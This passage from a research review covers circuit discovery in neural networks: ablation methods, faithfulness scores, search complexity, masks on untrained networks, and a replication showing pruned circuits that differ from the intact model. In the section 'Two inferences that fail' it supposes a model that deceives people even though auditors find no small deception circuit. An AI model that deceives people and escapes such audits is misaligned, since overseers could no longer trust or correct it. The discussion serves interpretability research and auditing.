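The evidence that other abilities survive mostly covers general knowledge and language. The detailed results for the maths heads cover four benchmarks of that kind and don't include code, swearing or rhyming, the other three abilities in the study. Bair and colleagues also excluded what they call universal heads before looking at specificity. In Llama 3.1 8B, disabling one such head in the second layer lowered scores by 81 points on mathematics, 63 on code and 38 on the general benchmarks. Excluding these heads is reasonable if the aim is to find specialized ones, but the remaining heads are then specific partly because the universal ones were removed.

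### Whether the two results conflict

The results appear to conflict mostly because the two teams removed different components. Bair and colleagues disabled five heads, about 0.5% of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B, and left every MLP intact. Li and Subramani ablated circuits drawn from the top 10% of all heads and MLP blocks, and MLP blocks tend to rank high.

Gemma 2 2B is the extreme case, with 26 MLP blocks and 24 nodes in an example's circuit. With integrated gradients, over 90% of the nodes in the task circuits were MLP blocks, and the circuits for Boolean logic and IOI were identical. Ablating nearly all the MLP blocks will damage performance on any task, whichever one the circuit came from. This can't fully explain the small specificity gap, because the gap was also close to zero in the Llama models, where MLP blocks made up between a quarter and a half of each circuit.

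One exception in Li and Subramani's data agrees with the other study. They split each pair of circuits into shared components and components found in only one of the two, this time counting only components that every example used. For five tasks, removing the components unique to a task damaged other tasks about as much as that task. For addition, removing them cut accuracy by 95% on addition and 25% on the other tasks. Both teams found components that matter particularly for arithmetic, and the data are compatible with a model that has a few such components alongside machinery that every task needs.

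The general conclusions are harder to reconcile. Bair and colleagues suggest that localized capabilities are a general principle of how transformers are organized. Li and Subramani doubt that circuits allow precise interventions on one behavior, and their results on five of six tasks support that doubt. Both teams used the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, so it would be straightforward to compare their findings directly by measuring the specificity gap on all of the tasks while ablating only heads, once with the universal heads and once without them.

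Even mathematics may not be a single computation inside a model. In Llama 3.2 1B, removing the five attention heads found for word problems cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, from 32.9% to 10.1%, but cut accuracy on plain arithmetic only from 51.7% to 49.7%. The search on arithmetic found five entirely different heads.

In the smaller Llama models, Bair and colleagues also found heads that seem to matter for a type of question rather than a subject. Disabling one head in the 3-billion-parameter model reduced accuracy to about chance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. Scores on most other benchmarks hardly changed. Someone who tested only the biology questions could have wrongly concluded that the head stores biological knowledge.

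### Skills that overlap by accident

Tasks can share neurons even when they have nothing in common. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) showed this in *On the creation of narrow AI* with small networks that compute parities, meaning whether the number of ones in a group of bits is odd. Some input bits specify which groups to use. The researchers trained networks on six groups of three bits, and on two larger tasks that depend on separate bits, each combining three of the groups.

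They then removed the neurons that mattered least for the first, larger task and briefly retrained the network on that task. In many networks, when no more neurons could be removed without losing the first task, the remaining neurons could still partly do the second. In other networks, the same procedure removed the ability to do the second task. The outcome depended strongly on the random seed, so the separation between two tasks in the data doesn't determine whether a network separates them.

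A task can also be made up of smaller tasks. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on a 16-bit parity together with the four 4-bit parities that compose it, and 27 learned the 16-bit task. When they trained 40 networks on the 16-bit parity alone, none learned it. They suggest that the successful networks compute the 4-bit parities first and then combine them. If so, a circuit for the 16-bit task would include the circuits for the 4-bit tasks, and ablating it would damage all five.

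Their language-model experiment used a much broader task, predicting Python files with Llama 3.2 1B. They removed either the components with the lowest attribution or random ones, then trained the remaining model further on Python. After moderate training, both versions predicted Python equally well. Michaud and colleagues conclude that the model does not seem to have a set of "Python" neurons, at least not one that attribution can identify.

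The retraining may rebuild what the pruning destroyed, which limits what one can infer. Python files also contain English comments, numbers and names from every subject, so predicting them draws on much of what the model has learned. The absence of a compact set of neurons for all of Python is therefore weak evidence about a task as narrow as closing a string. Michaud and colleagues add that their pruning method was simple and that a better one might separate skills more cleanly.

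### What the examples in a prompt contribute

A model can also pick up a task from examples in its prompt, which makes it possible to isolate what the examples add. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, start from an exact identity. For any attention head, the output with examples in the prompt is

u = wu′ + b

where u′ is what the head would output if it ignored the examples, w is the share of its attention that falls outside them, and b is what it reads from them. They averaged w and b over 32 prompts and applied the averages to new inputs without any examples.

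In one of the tasks, Qwen3 4B reversed a sequence of letters correctly 44% of the time with eight examples in the prompt, never without examples, and 39% of the time with the averaged values. So most of what the examples contribute is the same for every input, even though the letters differ. This fits the IOI result, in which sentences shared the features for their template but not those for the answer.

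Xiong and colleagues also tested where in the model this contribution matters. They removed the correction at one site at a time, where a site is all the heads in one layer at one token position. Much of the effect was concentrated in a few sites, which differed by task. For converting letters to capitals, the important sites were mostly at the fixed words of the prompt, such as "Output". For reversal, they were spread over the fixed words, the letters and the answer.

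They call these sites a sparse circuit, but removing one site at a time tests whether each site matters, not whether these sites are enough on their own. When they applied the correction only at the fixed words, Qwen3 4B still capitalized every sequence correctly, but its accuracy on reversal fell from 39% to 8%. They recommend the full set of sites as the robust choice across tasks. A site is also far larger than a neuron, so even a few sites would not be a small circuit of neurons.

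### Single weights without a task

Researchers can avoid choosing a task by explaining a part of the model over all the text it normally processes. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried this for single nonzero weights in MLPs. They set a weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 short rules that might describe those tokens. One rule covers the tokens around verbs of speech, such as "called" and "shouted".

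To test a rule, they restored the deleted weight only where the rule applies, and then only where it doesn't. Suppose deleting the weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it where the rule applies leaves an increase of 0.0002, that recovers 80% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else leaves an increase of 0.0009, that recovers 10%. A rule passes if the first figure is at least 75%, the second is at most 25%, and the rule applies to no more than half of all tokens.

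The researchers repeated the test on ten new samples of text and counted a weight as passing only if its average score was reliably high. In one of OpenAI's sparse models, 15% of the nonzero weights passed, and in a sparse model trained on simple stories, 9.6% did. In a dense model with the same architecture as the story-trained model, 1.5% passed, and in the dense model Pythia-70m, 0.4% did. An ICML 2026 abstract of the work, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives higher figures, 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. These match the results of testing each rule on a single new sample.

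Part of the difference between dense and sparse models may come from measurement, because few weights in the dense models had a large effect on the loss, and small effects are hard to distinguish from noise. But Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim still found more interpretable weights in the sparse models when they compared weights with similar effects. Even in the sparse models, only about a quarter of the weights with large effects passed the strict test. Most weights in these models therefore have no known short description that holds on all text, including some that may have an obvious role in the circuit for one task. A rule that passes the test describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

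## What follows when no small circuit is found

When researchers search a model for a small circuit for some task T and find none, they may conclude that T has no compact circuit. Spelled out, the argument is:

- The intact model performs T on a stated set of inputs.
- The search found no circuit with fewer than k units that stayed within the tolerance.
- The search would have found such a circuit if one existed.
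- The ablation did not break a circuit that works in the intact model.
- The score and the tolerance were fair.
- Therefore, T has no circuit with fewer than k of these units.

We can easily check whether the model performs T, but small changes in the inputs can change the answer. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The model receives a goal, such as "p and q", and a list of available facts, and must produce the exact next command. After reinforcement learning, one group of models solved 95.8% of problems like those they had trained on, but only 0.5% of a version with different distractors (facts the proof doesn't need) and 0.4% of problems with more deeply nested goals. A search for a circuit on those last two sets would fail because the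 models have almost no performance there for a circuit to preserve.

In one experiment, Sheng and Fu looked for the smallest circuit that kept the loss below a set limit. The search succeeded in 30% of cases at the strictest limit, 0.04, and in 76% at the loosest, 0.20. When no tested circuit met the limit, the procedure returned the one with the lowest loss, so a circuit size by itself doesn't show whether the search succeeded. Some of the failures probably come from the models, since the experiment included models that solved only about 5% of the harder problems.

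### How hard the search is

There are about 10⁷⁵⁷ ways to choose 200 of the MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, so every practical search takes shortcuts. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves limits on how reliable such shortcuts can be.

In the basic version of the problem, one is given an MLP, a single input and a number u, and must find a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the full network on that input when all other neurons are deleted. This problem has been proved NP-complete. Checking a proposed circuit is easy, because one only has to run it. But unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no method whose running time grows only polynomially with the network's size can find such a circuit in every network that has one.

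The problem becomes harder if the circuit has to match the network on all possible inputs. Even checking a proposed circuit then means showing that it doesn't fail on any input. Adolfi and colleagues proved that this version is complete for a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which most computer scientists believe contains harder problems than NP. They think the difference in difficulty between the two versions partly explains why circuits that work on a test dataset often fail on other inputs.

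Finding small circuits is no easier in shallow networks, and restricting the search to very small circuits doesn't help much. Trying every set of u neurons in a network of n neurons takes roughly nᵘ tests for small u, and under standard assumptions the exponent must grow with u for any algorithm. No efficient method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, or one whose size is arbitrarily close to the smallest in percentage terms.

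A search can efficiently find a working circuit with at least one neuron that it can't lose, which Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit. To see why this is easier, imagine deleting 1,024 neurons in a fixed order. The output is right at the start and wrong once they are all gone, so at some point a single deletion breaks it. Repeatedly halving the list finds such a point in ten tests. The neurons left just before that deletion form a working circuit. The next neuron to be deleted is essential to that circuit, but hundreds of the others may do nothing.

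ACDC, a widely used search method, tries removing components one at a time and deletes each one whose removal barely changes the output. According to Adolfi and colleagues, it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but unlikely to find the smallest ones. For example, if one neuron raises a logit and another lowers it by the same amount, removing either one alone changes the output, so ACDC keeps both, even though removing them together would leave the output unchanged.

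These are worst-case results about MLPs, and trained networks might be easier to search. Programs for satisfiability, another NP-complete problem, often work well in practice, and one can translate the single-input circuit problem into satisfiability. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have structure that makes the search easier, though they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. The theorems mean that a researcher can't rely on a general guarantee and needs evidence that the search works on networks like the one under study, but they don't show that any particular search missed a circuit.

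### Testing a search on planted circuits

Researchers can get this evidence by running the search on a network whose circuit is already known. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer, so the researcher knows which parts of the transformer the program uses. InterpBench, which Rohan Gupta and colleagues introduced in 2024, provides semi-synthetic transformers for the same purpose.

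Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, used two Tracr models to re-examine an earlier test in which none of three search methods fully recovered the known circuits. One method was ACDC, another learned a mask, and the third ranked components by their gradients. Miller and colleagues found that a mismatch between the searches and the circuits used as the answer key caused the failures.

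One of the models outputs, at each position in a text, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". Its circuit needs only four nodes: the input, one MLP, one attention head and the output. The earlier test counted the edge from the input to the attention head as part of the circuit. The model uses this edge only for each token's position, which is the same for every text of a given length. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the edge has to be in the circuit. It can be left out if its signal is instead replaced with the value from another input, because that preserves the position. The test's answer key was based on zero ablation, but the searches used replacement. Miller and colleagues changed the key to match the searches, and adapted two of the methods to rank edges instead of nodes. All three methods then recovered both circuits perfectly.

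This is encouraging about the methods, but it is weak evidence about how well they work on neurons in a dense language model. Tracr models get their weights from a compiler instead of training, each does a single task, and the planted parts are whole heads and MLPs. In a trained model, the circuit's neurons may also serve many other tasks. A more relevant test would be to train a dense model to do an extra task using a few chosen neurons, then check whether the search finds them.

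The higher the detection rate in such a test, the more strongly a failed search suggests that no small circuit exists. Suppose that, before searching, a researcher gives a 50% chance that a small circuit exists. If the search finds 80% of planted circuits of that size, a failure lowers the chance to 0.10/0.60, or 17%. If it finds 30% of them, the chance falls only to 0.35/0.85, or 41%.

### Searches that change their answer

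A researcher without planted circuits can at least repeat the search with different settings. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), by Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, did this for IOI in GPT-2 small. Changing several settings at once, including how the method resampled the data and how it pruned, produced many different circuits, and no method was consistently the most stable. If the settings matter this much, failing to find a small circuit with one combination is only weak evidence that other combinations would fail too. The choice of method also matters, since learned masks produced much smaller circuits than attribution did in the Python models.

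Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee against one kind of instability, the kind that comes from the choice of examples. Their method works with any search algorithm:

1. It makes 1,000 random copies of the list of examples, deleting each example from a copy with probability p.
2. It runs the search on every copy.
3. It keeps a component if the search reliably includes it in more than a share τ of the copies, and rules it out if the search reliably excludes it in more than that share. Otherwise it makes no decision and leaves the component out of the circuit.

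With 99.9% confidence, these decisions stay the same if someone adds, removes or replaces up to r examples, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers a single change. Deleting 90% of the examples from each copy would extend the guarantee to five changes but would leave the search with much less data.

In GPT-2 small, the certified circuits were also smaller. The ordinary search reached 100% accuracy on IOI with 30% of the edges, and the certified version with 12.9%. On Greater-Than, a number-comparison task, the figures were 4% and 1%. Some of this gain may come from tuning, because Anani and colleagues chose p and τ separately for each language task and reported the best result. Even so, anyone who concluded from the ordinary search alone that IOI needs 30% of the edges would have been wrong.

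The guarantee doesn't cover a change of ablation method or show that the circuit is the smallest possible. A search that misses the smallest circuit in the same way every time would still be stable. Ruling out a component means that the search reliably leaves it out, but the task might still need it. Work by Hadad, Katz and Bassan guarantees that a fixed circuit keeps working under small changes to the input, but Anani and colleagues note that the work is limited to small models and datasets. The statistical tests in *Hypothesis testing the circuit hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi and colleagues, 2024) don't involve a search, but they require a proposed circuit to test, so they can't establish that none exists.

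### When the test rejects a working circuit

A search can also find a good circuit and reject it because the test is unsuitable. Miller and colleagues reviewed seven studies that test or search for circuits by ablation and found that no two used the same procedure. They then varied the procedure for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, which had preserved 87% of the logit difference under the original procedure.

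The original study described the circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. Ablating connections instead gave much higher scores. When each token position was treated separately, which best matches the original description, the median score was well over 100%. Scores were lower when the ablation used activations from another sentence instead of averages, or when it ignored the distinction between token positions. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit made the wrong name more likely than the correct one. A search that required a score of 85% would therefore accept or reject the same circuit depending on how the ablation was done.

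The score also depends on the number of sentences used to compute the averages. The researchers' post about the work, *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, reports that about four sentences are enough to reproduce the 87% figure and that larger samples raise the score. The researchers suspect that averages over a few sentences still contain traces of particular names and push the model toward wrong answers.

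The score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the percentage is taken. Suppose the full model's logit for the right name exceeds its logit for the wrong name by 4 on one sentence and by 1 on another, and the circuit's differences are 3 and 1.5. Averaging the differences first gives 2.25/2.5, or 90%. Taking the percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 150%, which average 112.5%. The original study averaged first, and the other order gave substantially higher scores for the IOI circuit. The percentage for a single sentence can also be extreme when the full model's difference is small. If that difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the sentence scores 20,000%, and Miller and colleagues found outliers of this size. Scores varied widely even among more typical sentences, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual examples.

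Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation method partly determines the task. Replacing activations with their averages over IOI sentences preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to select the name. Zero ablation removes that information too, so the circuit also has to compute that a name is needed. A search that fails with zero ablation may therefore have been looking for a circuit for a larger task than the researcher intended. One way to check is to repeat the search with several ablation methods. If it fails with all of them, the ablation is less likely to be the cause.

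### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, the stricter test mentioned earlier, comes from Lawrence Chan and colleagues (2022) and has two conditions. If two values of a node are equivalent under an explanation, swapping one for the other should make no difference. If a node is irrelevant under the explanation, replacing its value with the one it takes on any other text should also make no difference.

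Gao and colleagues say their circuits don't fully meet either condition. Some come close to meeting the first, but others contain nodes whose exact values matter, such as the one holding the bracket average. In early experiments, the second condition alone was much harder to meet than mean ablation.

Mean ablation is easier to pass because it fixes each deleted node at a constant value, which adds no noise. If 100 deleted nodes each raise or lower the logit difference by 0.1, depending on the text, mean ablation removes this variation. Replacing each node's value with its value on a separately chosen random text instead adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 × √100 = 1. A circuit that prefers the right token by 1 logit would then be wrong about 16% of the time, compared with never under mean ablation.

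Gao and colleagues argue that the weaker test is still informative. Fixing nodes at their means can create combinations of values that never occur in practice, but this should hurt a circuit more often than help it. They also cite their necessity test, which the circuits passed. A comment on the replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, disagrees, because a search over a large network can choose nodes to delete whose effects happen to cancel. It recommends ablating nodes partially and at random instead.

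If causal scrubbing is a stricter test than mean ablation, some compact circuits that pass with mean ablation will fail it. A task could then have a compact circuit under mean ablation and none under causal scrubbing, though not the reverse. Full causal scrubbing is also often impractical because it follows every path from input to output separately, and Miller and colleagues note that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

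### What to extract and how to compare it

Sheng and Fu's Lean experiments show how much depends on the type of circuit and how researchers compare circuits. Their main models have eight layers and 1,024 attention heads, and range from dense to 90% sparse, which is still far less sparse than OpenAI's sparsest models. Four of the nine tasks need a single rule of logic, such as proving "p and q" from p and q, and the other five combine rules, as in "(p and q) or r".

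The researchers extracted three kinds of graph from each model:

- The core circuit contains only attention output channels and MLP neurons, chosen to preserve the model's answer.
- The extended support graph adds the parts that read from the residual stream, write to it and route information between positions.
- The fixed-loss pruning graph uses these finer parts too, but takes the smallest tested set that meets a loss budget.

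The core circuit is supposed to be compact, but on the combined tasks it contained between 51% and 78% of the available nodes on average, depending on how the researchers had trained the model. This doesn't show that the tasks need that many nodes. The search penalized size while learning the masks, but it then selected the most accurate mask and used size only to break ties. With a loss budget of 0.12, the fixed-loss graphs contained 25% of the available nodes on average, though this figure isn't directly comparable with the core circuit's because the graphs have different kinds of nodes.

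The loss budget even affected which models seemed to have the larger circuits. At a budget of 0.04, models first trained on both single-rule and combined problems had larger fixed-loss graphs than models first trained only on single-rule problems. At 0.08 and above, they had smaller ones.

Sheng and Fu also asked whether a dense model and a 75% sparse model use the same attention heads. They ranked the heads by how many selected connections pass through each one and compared the top ten in the two models. The overlap was 0.67, where 1 means identical sets. But many heads had the same number of connections, and the program had broken ties by their order in a list. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03.

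If the same 100 heads tie for first place in both models, taking the first ten on the list gives the same ten heads each time, an overlap of 1. If ten of the tied heads are instead chosen at random in each model, the two sets share about one head on average, an overlap of about 0.05.

A comparison of groups of connections also showed little in common between these two models. The table compares the dense model with each sparse model on problems both solved.

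| Share of weights set to zero | Overlap with the dense model | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.287 | 0.215 |
| 50% | 0.326 | 0.186 |
| 75% | 0.163 | 0.155 |
| 90% | 0.167 | 0.109 |

The overlap is close to chance at 75% sparsity but higher than chance at the other three levels, so the results don't show that dense and sparse models use unrelated circuits. An overlap score means little without a chance level and a rule for breaking ties, even when it compares two searches of the same model. Two searches of the 75% sparse model had an overlap of about 0.8, only slightly higher than the roughly 0.76 given by random choices from the same candidates.

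### Two inferences that fail

A failed search doesn't show that the model lacks the capability. The argument at the start of this section assumes that the model performs T, so it can't be evidence that the model doesn't. This matters for safety. Gao and colleagues suggest using sparse models linked to dense ones to study narrow but important behaviors, such as deception. If an auditor looked for a small deception circuit and found none, the model might still deceive people.

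A failed search for a small circuit does not show that the capability is spread evenly over the whole network, because a large set of nodes can still matter much more for one task than for closely related ones. In one of Sheng and Fu's sparse models, the circuit for "(p or q) or r" had 20,509 nodes that were not in the circuits for its simpler parts. That is about a quarter of all the attention output channels and MLP neurons. Ablating them cut accuracy on the combined task from 97.5% to 29.5% but left accuracy on the simpler tasks at 100%.

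The lack of a small circuit in one set of units also doesn't show that there is none in any other set. A rotation alone can turn a large circuit into a small one. For subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a thorough search of the MLP outputs could have correctly found no small circuit, even though one existed in the MLP activations, which are one matrix multiplication away from the outputs.

Trying more kinds of units can't establish that a task has no compact circuit in any units. If an analyst may use any invertible map to define new units, almost any task has a one-coordinate circuit, as Sutter and colleagues showed with untrained models. The claim is then trivially false, and it becomes meaningful only when limited to a specific set of units, such as the model's own neurons, rotations of its residual stream, or the features of a particular sparse autoencoder.

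## Small circuits that the model does not use

A search can also find a small circuit that the model does not use. Most searches accept a circuit if it performs nearly as well as the full model. Chen and colleagues, for instance, require its accuracy to be at most a small amount ε below the model's. A search that tries enough combinations of nodes may find one that meets this standard even though the full model computes the answer differently.

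The earlier network in which 100 neurons each carry a mixture of 21 variables shows how easily this can happen. With a random 20 of the neurons, readings of the variable x₀ are wrong about 13% of the time, because the other 20 variables no longer cancel. But there are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 neurons, and some of them do much better than average. Another variable cancels exactly if ten of the chosen neurons have the same sign for it as for x₀ and ten have the opposite sign. Half of the 100 neurons are of each kind, so the probability of this is

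C(50, 10)² / C(100, 20) ≈ 0.197

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If one treats the 20 variables as independent, which is only roughly right, they all cancel with a probability of 0.197²⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻¹⁵. That still leaves about four million sets of 20 neurons with no interference at all.

A set of 20 neurons can give the right reading of x₀ even if some interference remains. The 20 neurons give a signal of 20, so the reading is always right if the leftover contributions of the other variables add up to less than 20 in the worst case. By the same rough count, about one set in half a million meets this condition, so such sets can be found by drawing at random. Any of them would get a perfect score in a sufficiency test, even though the intact network reads x₀ from all 100 neurons and nothing in it distinguishes those 20 from the other 80.

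Choosing which nodes to delete is therefore a form of training. Gradient descent on a mask uses the same kind of examples and loss as gradient descent on weights, and the finished mask stores the result. Choosing 30 nodes out of 50,000 amounts to about 360 yes-or-no decisions, whereas memorizing which of two words should follow each of ten names takes only ten. The available nodes limit what a mask can do, but the number of decisions far exceeds what such a task needs.

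### Masks on untrained networks

Training a mask can make a network perform a task even if the network's weights never change. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019), Zhou, Lan and colleagues froze networks at their random starting weights and gave every weight an adjustable number that set the probability of keeping it. Gradient descent changed only these numbers. The masked networks reached 95.3% accuracy on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 65.4% on CIFAR-10 (small photographs). Both tests have ten categories, so guessing gets about 10% right, and a random mask left accuracy on MNIST at that level.

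The researchers then scaled up the weights that each mask kept to make up for the missing ones. If a mask kept a quarter of the weights in a layer, for example, they multiplied those weights by four. Accuracy rose to 97.8% on digits and 76.3% on photographs. The same networks scored 97.7% and 78.3% when the researchers trained their weights in the ordinary way.

Zhou and colleagues sum this up as "masking is training". They studied a pruning method that deletes the weights that are smallest after training. Many of those weights had shrunk during training, so setting them to zero moves them further in the same direction. In support of this, networks trained better when the researchers froze the deleted weights at zero than at their starting values. When they applied the mask from a trained network to its original random weights, the network got nearly 40% of the digits right.

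Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, extended the result to ImageNet, a test with 1,000 categories. They took a network with 69 million random weights and learned which 30% to keep. With only those 20.6 million weights, the network classified 73.3% of the images correctly, the same as a network with 21.8 million trained weights. Training all 69 million weights gave 78.1%.

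They explain this by counting subnetworks. If each subnetwork has a probability q of being good enough and there are S subnetworks, the probability that none is good enough is about (1 − q)ˢ. If q is one in a trillion and there are five trillion subnetworks, this is less than 1%. The formula assumes that subnetworks succeed independently, which is doubtful when they share most of their weights. Two of their results fit the argument. Accuracy was highest when the mask kept between 30% and 70% of the weights, where there are the most subnetworks to choose from. On CIFAR-10, accuracy also rose when they made the network wider while the mask kept the same number of weights.

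The effect also occurs in transformers that process language. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) learned masks that kept half the weights of a random transformer. On a German-to-English translation test, the masked transformer scored 29.45 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while a trained transformer scored 34.66. The gap was wider on a larger English-to-German test, where the masked transformer scored 17.29 and the trained one scored 27.51.

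These results differ from the lottery ticket hypothesis of Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin, which holds that a random network contains a sparse subnetwork that can reach the full network's accuracy if trained alone. The mask experiments leave the remaining weights unchanged, so the ability comes entirely from the choice of which weights to delete.

But these subnetworks are all large, keeping 30% to 50% of the weights, and accuracy fell as that share approached zero. The experiments therefore show that masking can make a network perform a task it never learned, but not that a dozen nodes are enough. A reader of the replication discussed next compared the search to sorting through randomly shaped pieces of metal until one works as a screw, and added that this doesn't make real screws uninformative. That is fair, but when a search finds a circuit in a trained model, we still need to know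 whether the model was using it.

### What the pruned circuits got wrong

The most direct evidence on this question comes from *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Jacob Drori's replication of the OpenAI experiment, posted on the forum LessWrong in February 2026. Drori trained one dense two-layer transformer with 1.4 million weights and three sparse ones with between 0.5 and 1.3 million nonzero weights, using two billion tokens of simple stories. The main OpenAI result mostly held up, although Drori did not match the models as closely as Gao and colleagues did. The circuits also looked interpretable. Drori then checked whether they worked the way the intact models do.

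The first task is to choose a pronoun. A model should continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" and "when mia was at the park," with "she". The task uses ten names, five male and five female. About ten nodes were enough.

For comparison, Drori replaced the right answers with nonsense. The circuit had to predict "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, as in "when rita went to the woods, when". No model would learn this from stories, but the search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of more than 95% for the required word. The real task needed fewer nodes, so circuit size carries some information, but finding a 30-node circuit for a task does not prove that the model can perform it.

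The model may actually use part of the nonsense circuit. It already distinguishes male from female names to choose pronouns, so the mask may only have had to connect that distinction to two new words. One could test this by splitting the ten names into two arbitrary groups that the model does not already distinguish.

A second problem is that one circuit for the real pronoun task leaves out the step the intact model uses to find the name. The circuit uses a single attention head, which in the intact model attends strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit contains none of the head's query or key channels, so in the circuit the head attends equally to every token. It still works because the value channels that the search kept are strongly active on names and almost inactive elsewhere. Suppose the value is 1 at the name and 0 at six other tokens. The head would output 0.9 with 90%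 of its attention on the name and about 0.14 with equal attention to all seven tokens. The weaker output is equally informative, and a later normalization step can amplify it.

Some nodes also had a different meaning in the circuit than in the intact model. In the simplified IOI task, the pronoun refers to the first of two people, as in "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her". One node in a circuit for this task is positive when the first name is female and makes "him" less likely. In the intact model, the same node's activation at the last token doesn't depend on the first name, so it can't be what makes "him" less likely after a female name. Similarly, one node detects questions in a circuit, but in the intact model its activation at the end of a sentence doesn't predict whether the sentence is a question.

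A third example is weaker evidence against the circuit. This node is negative on female names in the circuit and positive on male names in the intact model. If its values for male and female names were 2 and 0 in the intact model and 0 and −2 in the circuit, the difference between them would be the same, and a later layer could use it in the same way after a constant shift. A shift can't explain the other two nodes, which carry information in the circuit that they don't carry in the intact model.

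### Seventy-seven circuits and an untested case

The most serious failure appeared on sentences slightly different from those in the search. Drori's IOI sentences always paired a man with a woman, so two rules give the right pronoun:

- use the gender of the first name;
- use the opposite of the second name's gender.

The rules disagree when both people have the same gender. In "when mia went to the shop, rita urged", the first rule correctly gives "her" and the second gives "him". The intact model with a width of 3,072 was right 89% of the time on mixed pairs and 81% on same-gender pairs, so it can't be relying mainly on the second rule.

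Drori ran the search on this model 100 times with different random starting points and orders of the data. In 77 runs, the circuit met the loss limit of 0.15 that Gao and colleagues had used. Many of these circuits gave almost no probability to the right pronoun on same-gender pairs, as the second rule predicts. Others did well on those pairs, so searches with the same settings produced circuits that generalized in opposite ways.

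Some parts of the intact model may follow the second rule. The model does slightly worse on same-gender pairs, as one would expect if the first rule usually outweighed those parts. The search could then have isolated a real but minor part of the mechanism rather than the whole. Either way, someone who used such a circuit to predict the model's behavior on same-gender pairs would usually be wrong.

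### Normalization and replacement values

One source of these failures is normalization. Deleting most of a network shrinks the stream, so the last normalization step amplifies whatever remains. Suppose 40 nodes each add 0.1 in the direction of the right answer, for a total of 4, and normalization divides the stream by 10, leaving 0.4. A circuit that keeps only four of these nodes adds 0.4. If the rest of the stream has shrunk so much that normalization now divides by 1, the result is still 0.4, and the four nodes appear to have the same effect as all 40. The rescaling that Zhou and colleagues applied to their masked networks helped for a similar reason.

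Drori blocked this by recording the scaling factors from the intact model and using them in the pruned one. The circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss. They generalized better to same-gender pairs in the model with a width of 3,072, but worse in a narrower model. The worse generalization surprised Drori, who still considers freezing the factors the right procedure but not a complete solution. Both generalization results may partly reflect luck, because Drori tuned the search settings once for each model and reused them in all 100 runs.

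*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) found that normalization can also distort comparisons between dense and sparse image models. Zhang used learned masks to find circuits that decide whether an image belongs to a particular class. During the search, Zhang prevented each normalization step from dividing by less than it does in the full model. With this limit, the dense model's circuits agreed with the model's own decisions at 0.78, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Without it, the same circuits scored only 0.63. In models from which Zhang had pruned 90% of the weights, agreement fell only from 0.74 to 0.70 or 0.71. A comparison without the limit would therefore make the sparser models' circuits look smaller than they should. The same could be true of comparisons between dense and weight-sparse language models.

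The values that replace deleted activations are another possible source. Drori set them to zero, because this usually gave smaller circuits than using their means. In hindsight, Drori thinks that mean ablation might have been more faithful, although it would have meant about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. (A commenter with experience of similar experiments had generally found that mean ablation gives the smaller circuits, so the direction of the effect seems to depend on the setting.)

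*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) argues against both methods because zeros and means put the network in an unusual state. The circuit may then reflect how the remaining parts compensate instead of how they normally work. The paper uses counterfactual replacement, which gives the deleted parts the values they have on an altered sentence with a different right answer. These values push the network toward the wrong answer, and the circuit has to overcome them, so it is less likely to succeed by accident. However, a circuit can still leave out parts that handle what the two sentences have in common.

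*Optimal ablation for interpretability* replaces each deleted component with the constant that minimizes the loss. The resulting circuits are smaller and more accurate than those from earlier ablation methods. A constant is the same for every input, so it can't supply the answer by itself. But it can move the remaining nodes into a range where they respond differently, and fitting thousands of constants gives the search more freedom. So the circuits' smaller size is not in itself a reason to trust them more.

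### How far the criticism reaches

Drori concludes only that the results count against the pruning method, not against the idea of training models with sparse weights. Some evidence for sparse training doesn't involve pruning. For example, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* tests single weights across the whole training distribution, and the results favor the sparse models.

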